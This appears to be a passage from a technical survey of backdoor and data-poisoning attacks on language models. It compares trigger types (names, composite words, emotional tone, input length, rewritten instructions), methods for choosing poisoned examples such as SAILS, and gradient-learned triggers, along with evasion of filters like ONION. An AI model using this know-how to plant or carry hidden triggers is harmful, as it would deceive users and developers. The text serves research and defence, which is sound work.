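Triggers can also strengthen one another. Sivapiromrat and colleagues added trigger names whose words had embeddings (the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words) similar to those in the original name. Compared with training on one trigger, this raised the ASR of the original first name alone from 42.7% to 70.9%. With twenty words between first name and surname, the ASR rose from 43.7% to 86.4%. Extra names with less similar embeddings had almost no effect (43.0% and 45.7%), so the additional poisoned examples do not explain the gain by themselves.

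Sivapiromrat and colleagues present this as a wider vulnerability because more variations of the trigger work. Those extra variations also make the backdoor harder to hide. If a model misclassifies 71% of texts containing a common first name, many users who don't know about the attack will encounter the errors, and some may report them.

### Triggers made of several parts

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, tried to prevent accidental activation by requiring two common words to occur together, one in the instruction and one in the text the instruction applies to. A user might type either word by chance but is less likely to type both in the right places. The attacker in this study supplies a finished model and controls all of its training.

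When a trigger combines a word in the instruction with a word in the text, training only on examples that contain both does not teach the model to require both. In those examples, each word predicts the attacker's response as well as the pair does, so the model may learn to react to just one. Huang and colleagues therefore added "negative" examples, which contain part of the trigger but have the normal response. A trigger with n parts has 2^n − 2 incomplete combinations that contain at least one part. For two parts, these are the instruction word alone and the text word alone.

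Negative examples of these two types did not stop the backdoor from firing when both words appeared in the same part of the prompt, an arrangement the model had not seen in training. Huang and colleagues then added negative examples for three wrong arrangements: both words in the instruction, both in the text, and the two words swapped.

They measured the false-trigger rate, which is the share of inputs with an incomplete or misplaced trigger on which the model still gives the attacker's response, excluding inputs for which that response is correct. They tested seven arrangements of incomplete or misplaced triggers. The table shows results for three sizes of LLaMA, an earlier Meta model, in a task where the complete trigger should make the model label any message as "joy". Each cell gives the ASR followed by the highest of the seven false-trigger rates, in per cent.

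| Complete-trigger examples, relative to the original data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 / 3.0 | 15.9 / 2.5 | 16.1 / 1.8 |
| 1% | 28.1 / 16.7 | 70.0 / 24.4 | 50.8 / 39.4 |
| 3% | 100.0 / 2.1 | 89.9 / 3.6 | 96.5 / 2.9 |
| 5% | 98.3 / 0.7 | 100.0 / 1.5 | 50.3 / 0.9 |
| 10% | 99.9 / 1.7 | 98.2 / 2.7 | 100.0 / 1.2 |

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the models had only partly learned the condition. The largest one gave the attacker's label for 50.8% of inputs with the complete trigger, but also for 39.4% of those with only the text word. At 3%, false triggers were about as common as in an unpoisoned model. The largest model's attack success rate then fell from 96.5% to 50.3% at 5% before recovering. Huang and colleagues think that a model can learn the negative examples too well and stop responding to the complete trigger. They also conclude that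 larger models are harder to attack this way, but the evidence is weak because the results are so uneven.

In another model, GPT-J, halving the number of negative examples raised one false-trigger rate from about 3% to 35.1%. The poisoning rates count only examples with the complete trigger, so they understate how much data an attacker must plant. In a dataset of 16,000 messages, a 3% rate means 480 examples with the complete trigger, plus 480 of each of the five types of negative example, which contain a partial or misplaced trigger. Few outside contributors could supply all 2,880 crafted examples without attracting attention.

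Splitting the trigger makes each part of the prompt look less unusual. On a hate-speech dataset, adding one word to the instruction raised its perplexity by 374, while adding both raised it by 783. When Huang and colleagues applied the ONION filter, it removed none of the trigger words in the instruction and 12.1% of those in the text. In Liu and colleagues' tests of the same type of trigger on Llama 2, however, ONION cut the attack success rate from 96.7% to 25.8% on news classification and from 90.0% to 11.7% on general instructions. Liu and colleagues placed the words at random, whereas Huang and colleagues chose fixed positions, and the two groups may have set the filter differently. Composite triggers are also vulnerable to filters because deleting either word disables them.

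### Emotion as a trigger

Liu and colleagues used an emotional tone as the trigger, so it has no fixed words to delete. They had a language model rewrite 1% of the training instructions in a tone such as hostility or humility, without changing the task. For general instructions, they rewrote 364 of about 36,400 examples. The attack success rate was at least 98.25% in every combination of task and model. Clean accuracy in classification usually stayed within about two percentage points of the unpoisoned model's, but Mistral's fell from 95.3% to 90.2% on news articles.

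Emotional writing often contains capital letters, exclamation marks and emoji, so the models might have learned to respond to those rather than to emotion. To check, Liu and colleagues added these features to 500 neutral instructions. The average ASR was 3.4% with capital letters alone, 5.8% with repeated punctuation, 31.0% with emoji and 45.3% with all three. The full emotional rewriting gave 98.4%, and 93.1% after they removed these features. In a separate test, they rewrote emotional versions of 200 instructions in a neutral tone while keeping the meaning, and the ASR fell to 0%. These results support their claim that the models responded mainly to emotion.

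A backdoor of this type would also misfire. Nearly half of the neutral instructions with capitals, punctuation and emoji activated it, and a customer who was really angry probably would too. Some of the rewritten instructions contain insults and swearing, which anyone reading the data would notice. Filters probably did worse than a reader would. CUBE, which groups training examples and looks for a suspicious cluster, flagged none of the poisoned questions in the question-type dataset.

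### Length as a trigger

Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), in *MetaBackdoor*, used the length of the input as the trigger, which requires no change to its wording or style. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes tokens in parallel and relies on positional encoding for their order. This encoding also lets the model pick up how long the input is. In the simplest version, the poisoned examples are ordinary texts that exceed a chosen length, paired with the attacker's label. Other versions require a length within a certain range or an exact number of tokens.

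On news classification, a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave the attacker's label to 99.5% of texts above the length threshold, and to 96.9% of texts when the trigger was an exact length. A model without the backdoor gave that label 25% of the time, because it was one of four categories. Ninety poisoned examples were enough to reach an average attack success rate of 91.4%, though this varied by about 8.5 points.

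To find out what the model was responding to, Wen and colleagues then took texts of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the 90-token threshold, and changed only the position numbers that the model received. When they added the same amount to every position, the share of texts to which the model gave the attacker's label stayed at 24.2%. Doubling the spacing between positions raised it to 81.7%, and tripling the spacing raised it to 100%. The model was therefore sensitive to the distances between tokens, and wider spacing could make it treat a short text as a long one.

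The backdoor's firing rate rose gradually around the threshold. In a version that made the model reveal its system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a chatbot in advance), the threshold was 64 tokens, and the backdoor fired on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens and all inputs with 67. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the encoding, which changes smoothly from one position to the next. Clean examples also interfere more with a length trigger than with a rare token, because some of them will happen to have the right length. With 100 such examples in the training data, the ASR fell to 78.1% for an exact length but was still 94.9% for a threshold. A length trigger can also fire without anyone intending it, because a conversation may grow past the threshold.

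Wen and colleagues also combined length with a rare token, so that the backdoor would fire only in long enough texts containing the token. Much as Huang and colleagues had done, they included training examples that met only one of the two conditions and had a normal response. At first the backdoor also fired on the token in texts that were too short. They fixed this by giving more weight in training to normal responses near the length threshold. The two parts of a composite trigger are therefore not equally easy to learn, and the model needs more counterexamples for the easier one.

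A reader or filter that examines the words of a length-triggered input will find nothing wrong. Even at its most aggressive setting, ONION lowered the ASR only from 100% to 90.5%, by deleting enough ordinary words to bring some texts below the length threshold. Wen and colleagues suggest that a defender who suspects a length trigger could give the model texts with similar meanings but different lengths and check whether its behaviour changes abruptly.

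## Task instructions used as triggers

Most of the triggers described so far are in the text the model has to process, such as a film review. A prompt usually also describes the task, and Xu and colleagues used that description as the trigger. They call the first kind of trigger instance-level and the second instruction-level. Their attacker replaces only the instruction and leaves the text and its correct label unchanged.

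Xu and colleagues poisoned a film-review dataset in which the instruction asks whether a review is positive and the correct answer for a favourable review is "yes". The attacker takes 69 favourable reviews from a training set of 6,920 reviews, keeps the reviews and answers, and replaces each question with the same new instruction. After training, the model should answer "yes" whenever that instruction comes with a review, even a negative one. They also poisoned 1% of each of three other datasets: 77 forum posts, 32 tweets and 49 questions. The target label was "anger" for the tweets and "abbreviation" for the questions. For the forum posts, their list of datasets gives "hateful" as the target, but elsewhere they describe an attacker who wants hateful posts to pass as harmless.

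This attack suits the crowd worker mentioned earlier, who can write only the instructions. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023) presents another clean-label attack that uses the prompt itself as the trigger. According to *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast* (2024), that attack works for one task at a time and relies on handwritten prompts, which tend not to be the most effective. Xu and colleagues instead had a language model write the instruction.

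### Inferring an instruction from wrong answers

A poisoned instruction should describe the task sensibly, so that nobody reading the data notices it, but differ enough from the usual instruction for the model to learn a new association. To find one, Xu and colleagues gave ChatGPT six film reviews with reversed labels, told it that a friend had produced the labels by following an instruction, and asked it to complete that instruction. ChatGPT tended to write the standard request to label the sentiment, so they ruled that answer out in the prompt and pointed out that the labels were flipped. They call the result an induced instruction.

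ChatGPT was given examples with reversed labels and asked to infer the instruction, but the instructions it wrote don't ask for the opposite of the right label. For film reviews, it wrote a request for an honest opinion of each one, and for tweets a request for the true emotion. The instructions for forum posts and questions are ordinary requests to classify them. The reversed labels appear only in the prompt to ChatGPT, never in the training data. The trained model gives wrong answers because it has learned to associate the instruction with one label, so the attack doesn't depend on ChatGPT explaining the reversed labels correctly.

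Raghuram and colleagues object that nothing in the prompt to ChatGPT ensures an inconspicuous trigger, and that a human reader or another language model could spot it. The film-review instruction partly supports this objection, because "Yes" correctly answers the original question but is an odd reply to a request for an opinion. Each poisoned pair is clean-label only when judged against the original question, which the attacker removed.

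### Twelve ways to change an instruction

Xu and colleagues compared the induced instruction with eleven simpler changes. Some insert or swap a single word or token, others insert a phrase, and the rest replace the whole instruction. They trained FLAN-T5 for three epochs on each dataset and repeated every run with three different selections of poisoned examples. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

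| Change to the instruction | Film reviews | Hate speech | Emotion | Question type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap one word for a synonym | 7.6 | 35.0 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 12.4 |
| Insert one fixed rare token | 6.1 | 35.4 | 45.7 | 0.5 | 21.9 |
| Insert one of five rare tokens | 6.7 | 40.4 | 8.7 | 35.6 | 22.8 |
| Insert a made-up marker | 10.3 | 45.6 | 44.4 | 96.9 | 49.3 |
| Insert a word for the target label | 17.1 | 72.1 | 55.9 | 100.0 | 61.3 |
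| Insert an unrelated sentence | 48.0 | 84.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 35.6 |
| Insert a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions | 7.6 | 100.0 | 60.4 | 2.1 | 42.5 |
| Replace all with the unrelated sentence | 63.4 | 84.9 | 30.1 | 84.0 | 65.6 |
| Replace all with an irrelevant question | 96.2 | 97.9 | 27.6 | 100.0 | 80.4 |
| Replace all, rare sentence structure | 90.9 | 82.7 | 71.3 | 98.2 | 85.8 |
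| Replace all, biblical style | 97.1 | 94.1 | 61.3 | 99.9 | 88.1 |
| Replace all with the induced instruction | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.5 | 99.1 | 95.4 |

Clean accuracy never fell more than 0.25 points below the unpoisoned model's. The induced instruction also gave high attack success rates on GPT-2 and LLaMA2, which have a different architecture from FLAN-T5.

In Xu and colleagues' results, only the attacks that replace the whole instruction consistently beat the instance-level ones. The weakest of them reached 65.6%, while the best instance-level attack averaged 46%. Five of the seven attacks that insert or swap something in the instruction did worse than 46%. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that all three types of instruction attack consistently beat instance-level attacks.

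The induced instruction beat the other replacements on average only because of the emotion dataset, where it reached 88.5% and the next best replacement reached 71.3%. On the other three datasets, the irrelevant question, which was about applying for a doctorate, averaged 98.0% and the induced instruction 97.7%. Raghuram and colleagues remark that the study did not show induced instructions to be more effective than other triggers, which is true for those three datasets. The emotion dataset had the fewest poisoned examples, 32, so the wording may matter more when the model has few examples to learn from. Testing this would require repeating the experiments with the same number of poisoned examples in each dataset.

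The biblical and rare-structure versions are not independent of the induced instruction either. Xu and colleagues describe them as rephrasings of the original instruction, but their printed examples rephrase the induced one. The high scores of these versions may be partly due to ChatGPT's wording, or they may show that replacing the whole instruction with any other works about as well.

### More attention, or an easier signal

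Xu and colleagues conjecture that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the texts the instructions apply to. If that were the main reason, moving a trigger from the text into the instruction should strengthen it considerably. Two of their triggers allow a direct comparison. Moving the set of five rare tokens into the instruction raised its average from 17.1% to 22.8%. Moving the unrelated sentence raised its average from 21.2% to 35.6%, but helped on only two of the four datasets. Replacing the whole instruction with that sentence raised the average by another 30 points, about twice the gain from moving it.

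A simpler explanation is that a rewritten instruction is a large, constant signal that sets poisoned examples apart from clean ones. The clean examples within each dataset share one instruction, so a model can tell the two groups apart from the instruction alone. If this explanation is right, a slight change to the instruction should fail as a trigger. The synonym swap did fail, and its average success rate was probably little more than the background error rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its similarity to the original instruction. However, they picked the word to replace at random, which weakens this evidence slightly, because if the word varied between examples, the model had no constant signal to learn.

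The irrelevant question is more informative because it doesn't mention reviews, posts or any of the labels, and a model can't arrive at "yes" by obeying it. It still worked almost every time on three datasets. This counts against Xu and colleagues' broader claim that the models follow malicious instructions blindly, because there is no malicious instruction to follow. But the signal's size can't fully explain the results, since the same question reached only 27.6% on the emotion dataset. In that dataset, a list of possible emotions follows each tweet, and Xu and colleagues left it in place when they replaced the instruction before the tweet. The list still showed the model what the task was, which may have weakened the association with an irrelevant question. The induced instruction did far better with the same list in place, so some of the difference must come from the wording or from chance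 variation between runs.

The linear model from earlier suggests another reason why complete replacement works. Without the question, the model has little basis for answering "yes" to a favourable review, so training increases the trigger's weight more. In the earlier example of a plainly favourable review, the score would fall from 3 to about 0, and the push on the trigger's weight would rise from about 0.05 to 0.5. A clean-label example with a replaced instruction might therefore teach the trigger almost as strongly as a false label would. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but measuring the untrained model's loss on each kind of poisoned example would be an easy way to check.

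Longer triggers also work better than shorter ones when they appear outside the task description. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studied backdoors in tool-using models, using combinations of one to five words in the user's query as triggers. The attack success rate was above 94% in every configuration and rose with the number of words. Single words set off the backdoor on about 1% of 5,000 ordinary queries, while combinations of two or more did so on at most 0.3%. The gains were small because the shortest triggers already worked well.

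A trigger in the text can work as well as a rewritten instruction if the attacker has more examples. Raghuram and colleagues' three-word phrase did so on the same film reviews, but they used 181 poisoned examples and ten epochs of training, compared with 69 examples and three epochs for Xu and colleagues. Raghuram and colleagues' attacks also failed with fewer poisoned examples. When they poisoned 1% of the positive reviews instead of 5%, about 36 examples, none of their three single-word triggers succeeded more than 10% of the time. Xu and colleagues' comparison therefore shows that a rewritten instruction needs fewer poisoned examples and less training, but not that models are especially susceptible to triggers in instructions. A fairer test would put triggers of the same length in the text and in the instruction, and keep the original question in both versions.

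### Reusing an instruction and reusing a model

Xu and colleagues report two kinds of transfer. In one, which they call instruction transfer, they took the instruction that ChatGPT had induced for film reviews and used it to poison the other three datasets. In the question dataset, for example, a request for opinions on reviews preceded some questions about abbreviations. On all three datasets, this instruction was more effective than the best instance-level attack and nearly as effective as the best instruction attacks.

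Instruction transfer saves the attacker only the work of writing a new trigger, because each dataset still has to be poisoned. The transfer is more interesting as evidence of how the backdoor works. A request about reviews makes no sense before a question about abbreviations, and whatever ChatGPT inferred from the flipped film reviews is irrelevant to the new labels. The trigger still works, as one would expect if the model mainly learns that the instruction differs from the usual one.

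Poison transfer extends an attack to other datasets without further poisoning. For each of the four datasets, Xu and colleagues took the poisoned model with the highest attack success rate and tested it on 15 datasets it had not been trained on. The tasks included deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding the noun a pronoun refers to, choosing a sensible continuation, judging sentiment and classifying news articles by topic. They report high attack success rates and conclude that the link between the instruction and the target label is strong enough for the model to ignore what comes after the instruction.

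Their measure is hard to interpret because it counts any output of the original target label as a success, whatever the possible answers in the new task. For a model poisoned on film reviews, it counts a "yes" when the model is asked whether one sentence follows from another. An unpoisoned model would also answer "yes" to many such questions, and if half the correct answers are "yes", it could score about 50% without making a mistake. For a model poisoned on the question dataset, the measure counts the answer "abbreviation" to the same question. An unpoisoned model is unlikely to give that answer, so a high score is clear evidence that the backdoor fired, but any user would see at once that something was wrong. The attack is most dangerous when the target label is a plausible wrong answer in the new task, and a single success rate doesn't separate those cases from the rest.

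Wan and colleagues planted triggers in the text of some tasks and found that they worked in others. Xu and colleagues write that this kind of transfer isn't possible for the instance-level attacks they compared, which is too strong as a general claim about triggers in the text. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on a single dataset, so their warning that one poisoned task among thousands could affect all the others is an extrapolation.

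### Activation by part of an instruction

A poisoned instruction can still trigger the backdoor after most of it has been removed. Xu and colleagues encoded the induced instructions for film reviews and hate speech in three ways: with base64 and MD5, two standard ways of converting text into a string of characters, and with a compressed version that ChatGPT wrote and that people can't easily read. They used the encoded strings as the poisoned instructions during training, then cut 15%, 50% or 90% from the end of each string at test time. Even the remaining 10% produced a high attack success rate (ASR). For an MD5 string, which has 32 characters, that is about three characters.

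This seems to contradict Raghuram and colleagues, whose three-word phrase lost most of its effect when only its last word remained. Two differences between the tests probably explain the gap. Unlike a common English word, the start of an encoded string resembles nothing else in the training data. Raghuram and colleagues also kept the usual question in every prompt, so the model still had a normal task to carry out, whereas Xu and colleagues removed it.

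The model may have learned to give the target label whenever the usual instruction is missing, rather than learning a particular instruction. This would fit nearly all of the results in this section. A fragment of the poisoned instruction would trigger the target label as readily as the whole, and it wouldn't matter whether the wording was relevant. Changing one word of the usual instruction wouldn't work as a trigger, because the result would still look like the usual instruction. Clean accuracy wouldn't expose such a rule if every clean test input came with the usual instruction. Researchers could test for it by giving a poisoned model several harmless instructions it had never seen and counting how often it answered with the target label.

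Whether the model learns the attacker's specific instruction or reacts to any unfamiliar wording affects how well the attack stays hidden. A backdoor that fires on any unfamiliar wording would misfire for every customer who phrased the request in their own way, and the developer would soon find out. But a large instruction-tuning set contains many wordings of many tasks, so unfamiliar wording wouldn't predict the attacker's chosen output, and the model would have to learn the attacker's instruction itself. Experiments on datasets with one instruction each can't show how many poisoned examples that would take.

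### Beyond classification

Xu and colleagues worked almost entirely with English classification data, apart from case studies in which the same method made models return empty answers or fixed strings. Their main comparison used FLAN-T5, whose largest version has 11 billion parameters. They also poisoned LLaMA2 models of up to 70 billion parameters, but trained only adapters for them. They ask readers to interpret their success rates conservatively, and a figure of 95% may not carry over to newer models. Li and colleagues summarise the attack in their 2026 survey, but it is not among the three instruction-poisoning attacks they reran on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Some of those reruns gave very different results from the original papers.

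*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to longer, free-form writing. The trigger is the task itself, so a user activates the backdoor by asking for that kind of text. The researchers added ten examples of one task, such as writing a poem from a title or a story from a list of facts, to 1,000 clean training examples from 20 other tasks. In the poisoned responses, a certain year, animal, place or name appeared once or five times. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and a second model rated how naturally the inserted detail fitted so that the most natural version could be used for training.

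They fine-tuned 12 models of 2 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often the chosen detail appeared in new poems. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 38.8% over all models and settings. In its most vulnerable setting, every model but one exceeded 70%, and the highest ASR was 91.5%. On other tasks, the detail appeared in an average of 0.47% of outputs. Larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. Mentioning the detail five times in each poisoned response gave roughly twice the ASR of mentioning it once, which again suggests that a stronger signal is easier to learn. Backdoors that inserted any year from a set worked better than those that always inserted the same year, but for people's names, a single fixed name worked far better. The ASR fell from 34% when the task called for 100 words to 12% when it called for 1,000.

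The choice of training data probably favoured the attack. None of the 1,000 clean examples came from the poisoned task, so the model never saw an ordinary poem that would have weakened the association. Yan and colleagues' experiments with the politician suggest that even a modest number of such examples would have lowered the success rate. Sun and colleagues took their tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, where each task comes with a written definition. A model trained on ten poems with the same definition may have learned that wording, as Xu and colleagues' models may have done, rather than learning to recognise any request for a poem. Testing the backdoor with requests in users' own words would distinguish the two. Researchers have begun to study how to audit models for task-level poisoning, as in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026).

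## Choosing poisoned examples and triggers by optimization

An attacker who can add only a limited number of examples must choose which texts to poison and which trigger to put in them. In most experiments so far, researchers thought up the trigger themselves and picked the texts with little or no search, but an attacker can also make either choice by optimization. Wan and colleagues fixed their trigger in advance and searched for good examples to put it in. Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, searched for the trigger instead. They present their method as a more efficient alternative to Wan and colleagues' search, although the two methods solve different problems.

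### Scoring candidate texts

Wan and colleagues first built a pool of candidate examples by using a program to replace people's names in existing datasets with the trigger, which was also a name. This produces many natural-looking texts that contain the trigger, and the attacker then has to choose the ones that would best teach it to the model.

Their answer comes from the linear classifier described earlier, which gives each text a score z and a probability p of "positive". If the training label is "positive", the loss is −log p. The slope of this loss with respect to z is −(1 − p), which equals −1/(1 + e^z). Raising the trigger's weight by one unit raises z by x_T, the number of times the trigger occurs in the text. Multiplying the two gives the slope for the trigger's weight that appeared earlier:

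slope = −x_T / (1 + e^z) = −x_T × (1 − p)

Suppose two texts are both labeled "positive". The first mentions the trigger three times and has a score of −2, so the classifier predicts "negative". Its slope is −3/(1 + e^−2), or about −2.64. The second mentions the trigger once and has a score of 2, so its slope is −1/(1 + e^2), or about −0.12. The first text therefore raises the trigger's weight about 22 times as much as the second. The number of mentions accounts for a factor of 3, and the classifier's wrong prediction for a factor of about 7.4.

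Because the attacker can't see the victim's weights, Wan and colleagues took the probabilities from a proxy model, an instruction-tuned model that they had trained themselves. They scored each text as follows:

score = normalized trigger count − normalized probability of the target label

Normalizing means rescaling each quantity so that the lowest value in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Imagine a pool in which texts mention the trigger between one and four times, and the proxy's probability of "positive" runs from 0.05 to 0.95. A text with three mentions and a probability of 0.20 scores 0.67 − 0.17 = 0.50. A text with one mention and a probability of 0.80 scores 0 − 0.83 = −0.83. The attacker sorts the pool by score and takes the texts at the top. (The scores that illustrate the rule in the original paper don't follow from it. One text there has more mentions and a lower probability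 than another, yet a lower score.)

The rule subtracts a text's scaled probability from its scaled trigger count, whereas the slope is the count multiplied by one minus the probability, so the two can rank texts differently. In the imaginary pool, a text with four mentions and a probability of 0.95 scores 0, and so does a text with one mention and a probability of 0.05. In the linear model, the first would push the trigger's weight by 0.2 and the second by 0.95. This matters little for the few texts at the top of the list, which rank high on both measures, but more for an attacker who needs hundreds. Wan and colleagues didn't compare their rule with the product, and a language model may not follow the linear model closely enough for the difference to matter.

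The search has side effects. In a clean-label attack, it selects texts labelled "positive" that the proxy classifies as negative, and many of these are simply mislabelled. Wan and colleagues removed them by hand. In a dirty-label attack, it favours very negative texts, which the attacker then mislabels. It also favours repetition, and a one-sentence film review that contains the same name three times is likely to look odd to a reader.

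### Does the rule beat random selection?

Wan and colleagues tested this with 100 dirty-label examples, measuring how often a model misclassified triggered texts from tasks they hadn't poisoned. Random selection did better on sentiment tasks, with a misclassification rate of 83.8% against 69.2% for the rule. The rule did better on toxicity tasks, with 70.7% against 37.7%. Weighting the test set's four sentiment tasks and nine toxicity tasks equally gives averages of about 70% for the rule and 52% for random selection.

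Wan and colleagues prefer the rule because it spreads the poison across a wider range of datasets, and they note that the toxicity datasets differ more from one another. They don't explain why the rule did worse on sentiment. It may be because texts that mention the trigger many times resemble ordinary reviews less than randomly chosen texts do.

These figures are also hard to reconcile with Wan and colleagues' other results. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 92.8%, also with 100 dirty-label examples, which is well above the rule's figure in either group of tasks here. The ablation probably used a different model or different settings, but they don't specify which. A single comparison, in which the rule did better on one group of tasks and worse on the other, is modest evidence for the rule.

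For a long time, backdoor researchers usually chose which examples to poison at random, according to *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023). Some researchers had already found that poisoned examples contribute unequally to an attack. In an experiment in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023), removing the poisoned examples that the model forgot least often during training weakened the attack less than removing poisoned examples at random.

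### Examples that work as a set

Scoring texts one at a time also ignores how they combine. Let R be the ASR after training on a set of poisoned examples. A method that adds up individual scores assumes that

R = c + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …

where c is a constant and each a is the contribution of one example. In practice there may be further terms for pairs and larger groups. The term for a pair is negative if the two examples teach much the same thing, and positive if they achieve more together than their separate contributions would suggest.

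These interactions can be very large. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Llama 3 8B, a chat model from Meta. In one test, the trigger was a date and the planted behaviour was refusing ordinary requests. They built a set one example at a time, trying every possible addition at each step and keeping the best. The ASR was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that worked best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the best one reached 0%. The set that reached 76% covered astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. Effective examples also tended to be open-ended requests, such as asking for a description, where a refusal can plausibly replace the whole answer.

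Finding such sets is difficult because there are so many of them. A pool of 900 candidates contains about 27 billion different sets of four, and the only sure way to measure one is to fine-tune a model on it. Muhamed and colleagues' method, SAILS, uses a second, much smaller model to decide which sets are worth testing:

1. Fine-tune the target model on 500 randomly chosen sets and record how well each one plants the backdoor.
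2. Train the small model to predict that result from the text of a set.
3. Use it to score 500,000 new sets, then fine-tune the target model on ten of them, mostly the highest-scoring ones.
4. Add the new results to the small model's training data and repeat.

The final choice is always a tested set, so the small model's shortlist only needs to include one good set.

The table compares SAILS with random search and with influence scores, which use a model's gradients to estimate how much each training example affects its output. It shows the attack success rate (ASR), as a percentage, for three planted behaviours, with two to five poisoned examples among 100 to 200 clean ones. The last three methods in the table each had 1,500 trial runs, and "best" means the poisoned set with the lowest loss on a separate group of triggered prompts.

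| How the set was chosen | Refusing ordinary requests | Printing a destructive command | Agreeing to harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average set) | 4 | 39 | 28 | 24 |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39 | 76 | 52 | 56 |
| Best of the 1,500 sets with the highest influence scores | 58 | 68 | 41 | 56 |
| SAILS | 72 | 92 | 67 | 77 |

With equal numbers of trials, choosing sets by influence score worked no better on average than choosing them at random. The study's headline result is a 30-point advantage for SAILS over influence methods, but this compares 1,500 trials of SAILS with only 10 of the other methods. With equal trials, the advantage was 21 points. That figure still slightly favours SAILS, because Muhamed and colleagues report the best of its several versions for each behaviour, and two versions differed by 4 to 8 points.

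Searching a larger pool for high-scoring examples can also weaken the attack. In a small model with 360 million parameters, enlarging the pool from 900 candidates to 50,000 produced sets with higher influence scores, but their ASR fell from 36% to 16% because the scores overestimated the effect of the chosen examples. With the same larger pool, SAILS improved from 60% to 68%. Wan and colleagues' rule also ranks texts one at a time, so a very large pool might cause the same problem there, though none of these studies tested that.

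In their main experiments, Muhamed and colleagues calculated every weight update from the whole training set at once to make the runs repeatable. This is an unusual way to train, which limits what the experiments can show about real developers. When they doubled the clean data and kept the poisoned sets the same, the ASR of the SAILS sets fell to 0%. The earlier reasoning about batches can explain why this differs from Souly and colleagues' finding that adding clean data hardly mattered. When every update uses all the data, adding clean data dilutes the poison in each update without increasing the number of updates. With ordinary small batches, the same doubled dataset gave an ASR of up to 71% in individual runs, though the results varied from run to run.

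### Learning a trigger from gradients

Qiang and colleagues tackled the choice of trigger. They looked for a single token that, added to the end of almost any text, makes a model more likely to give the attacker's chosen answer. If I is the instruction, x₁ to x_N are N different texts, δ is the trigger and y_T is the target answer, the aim is to find the δ that minimizes

(1/N) × [loss(I, x₁ + δ → y_T) + … + loss(I, x_N + δ → y_T)]

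Using many texts matters because a token that works for one review may do nothing for the next.

A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so testing each one on every text would be slow. Gradients can identify a smaller set of tokens to test. The gradient g shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each number of the trigger's embedding. Changing the embedding from e_old to e_new changes the loss by approximately (e_new − e_old) · g, where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current trigger were at (0, 0) and g were (−2, 1). The estimated change in loss would be −2 for a token at (1, 0), −1.5 for one at (0.5, −0.5) and +1 for one at (0, 1). The first two look promising because they should lower the loss.

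These are only estimates, since the loss isn't linear and a replacement token can be far from the current one. The algorithm therefore takes the tokens with the best estimates, picks a random subset of them and runs the model on each to measure the real loss. It keeps the best token and repeats. The random subset helps it avoid settling too early on a mediocre choice.

The attacker then adds the selected token to the end of 40 texts in a training set of 4,000, a poisoning rate of 1%, and leaves the instructions and labels unchanged. Qiang and colleagues describe the attack as clean-label and say the 40 texts are chosen at random. For the model to associate the token with "positive", though, most of those texts would presumably need to be positive already.

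Qiang and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of LLaMA2 and two of FLAN-T5 for two epochs, and tested them on film reviews, on sorting voice-assistant requests into 18 subject areas, and on school mathematics problems. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent on triggered inputs, except in the "Unpoisoned" column, where the inputs had no trigger. A lower figure means a more effective attack. The rare token is a meaningless two-letter string. For the next column, the researchers asked ChatGPT to suggest a word that would push a model towards the target answer.

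| Model | Inputs | Unpoisoned | Rare token | ChatGPT's word | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Negative reviews | 96.5 | 3.1 | 56.6 | 16.1 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Negative reviews | 96.1 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 2.9 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | Negative reviews | 94.5 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 8.0 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | Negative reviews | 96.1 | 96.1 | 98.9 | 7.5 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Assistant requests | 91.8 | 38.6 | 13.2 | 16.4 |
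| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Assistant requests | 93.0 | 41.2 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| FLAN-T5, 3 billion | Assistant requests | 91.0 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 31.2 |
| FLAN-T5, 11 billion | Assistant requests | 91.6 | 91.4 | 85.4 | 22.0 |

On FLAN-T5, the learned token worked when the simpler triggers almost always failed. Xu and colleagues also found a rare token nearly useless on FLAN-T5 when the labels stayed correct. On LLaMA2, the learned token's advantage is much less clear. The rare token beat it on film reviews in the smaller model, and ChatGPT's word did slightly better on assistant requests in both models. Qiang and colleagues claim a greater drop in performance than any baseline, but their LLaMA2 figures don't support this, though the learned token is the only one of the three that worked in every row of the table.

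Qiang and colleagues summarise each attack with a performance drop rate, which is 1 minus the ratio of the poisoned model's accuracy on triggered inputs to the unpoisoned model's accuracy. For the learned token, this was 40.7% to 54.6% on the film reviews in the table and 65.7% to 82.1% on assistant requests. The two ranges aren't comparable because a model that calls every review positive still gets the positive half right, so a perfect attack on film reviews scores about 50%. The larger FLAN-T5 model exceeded this, at 54.6%, because its accuracy on positive reviews had also fallen, from 98.0% to 80.6%, which the attacker did not want.

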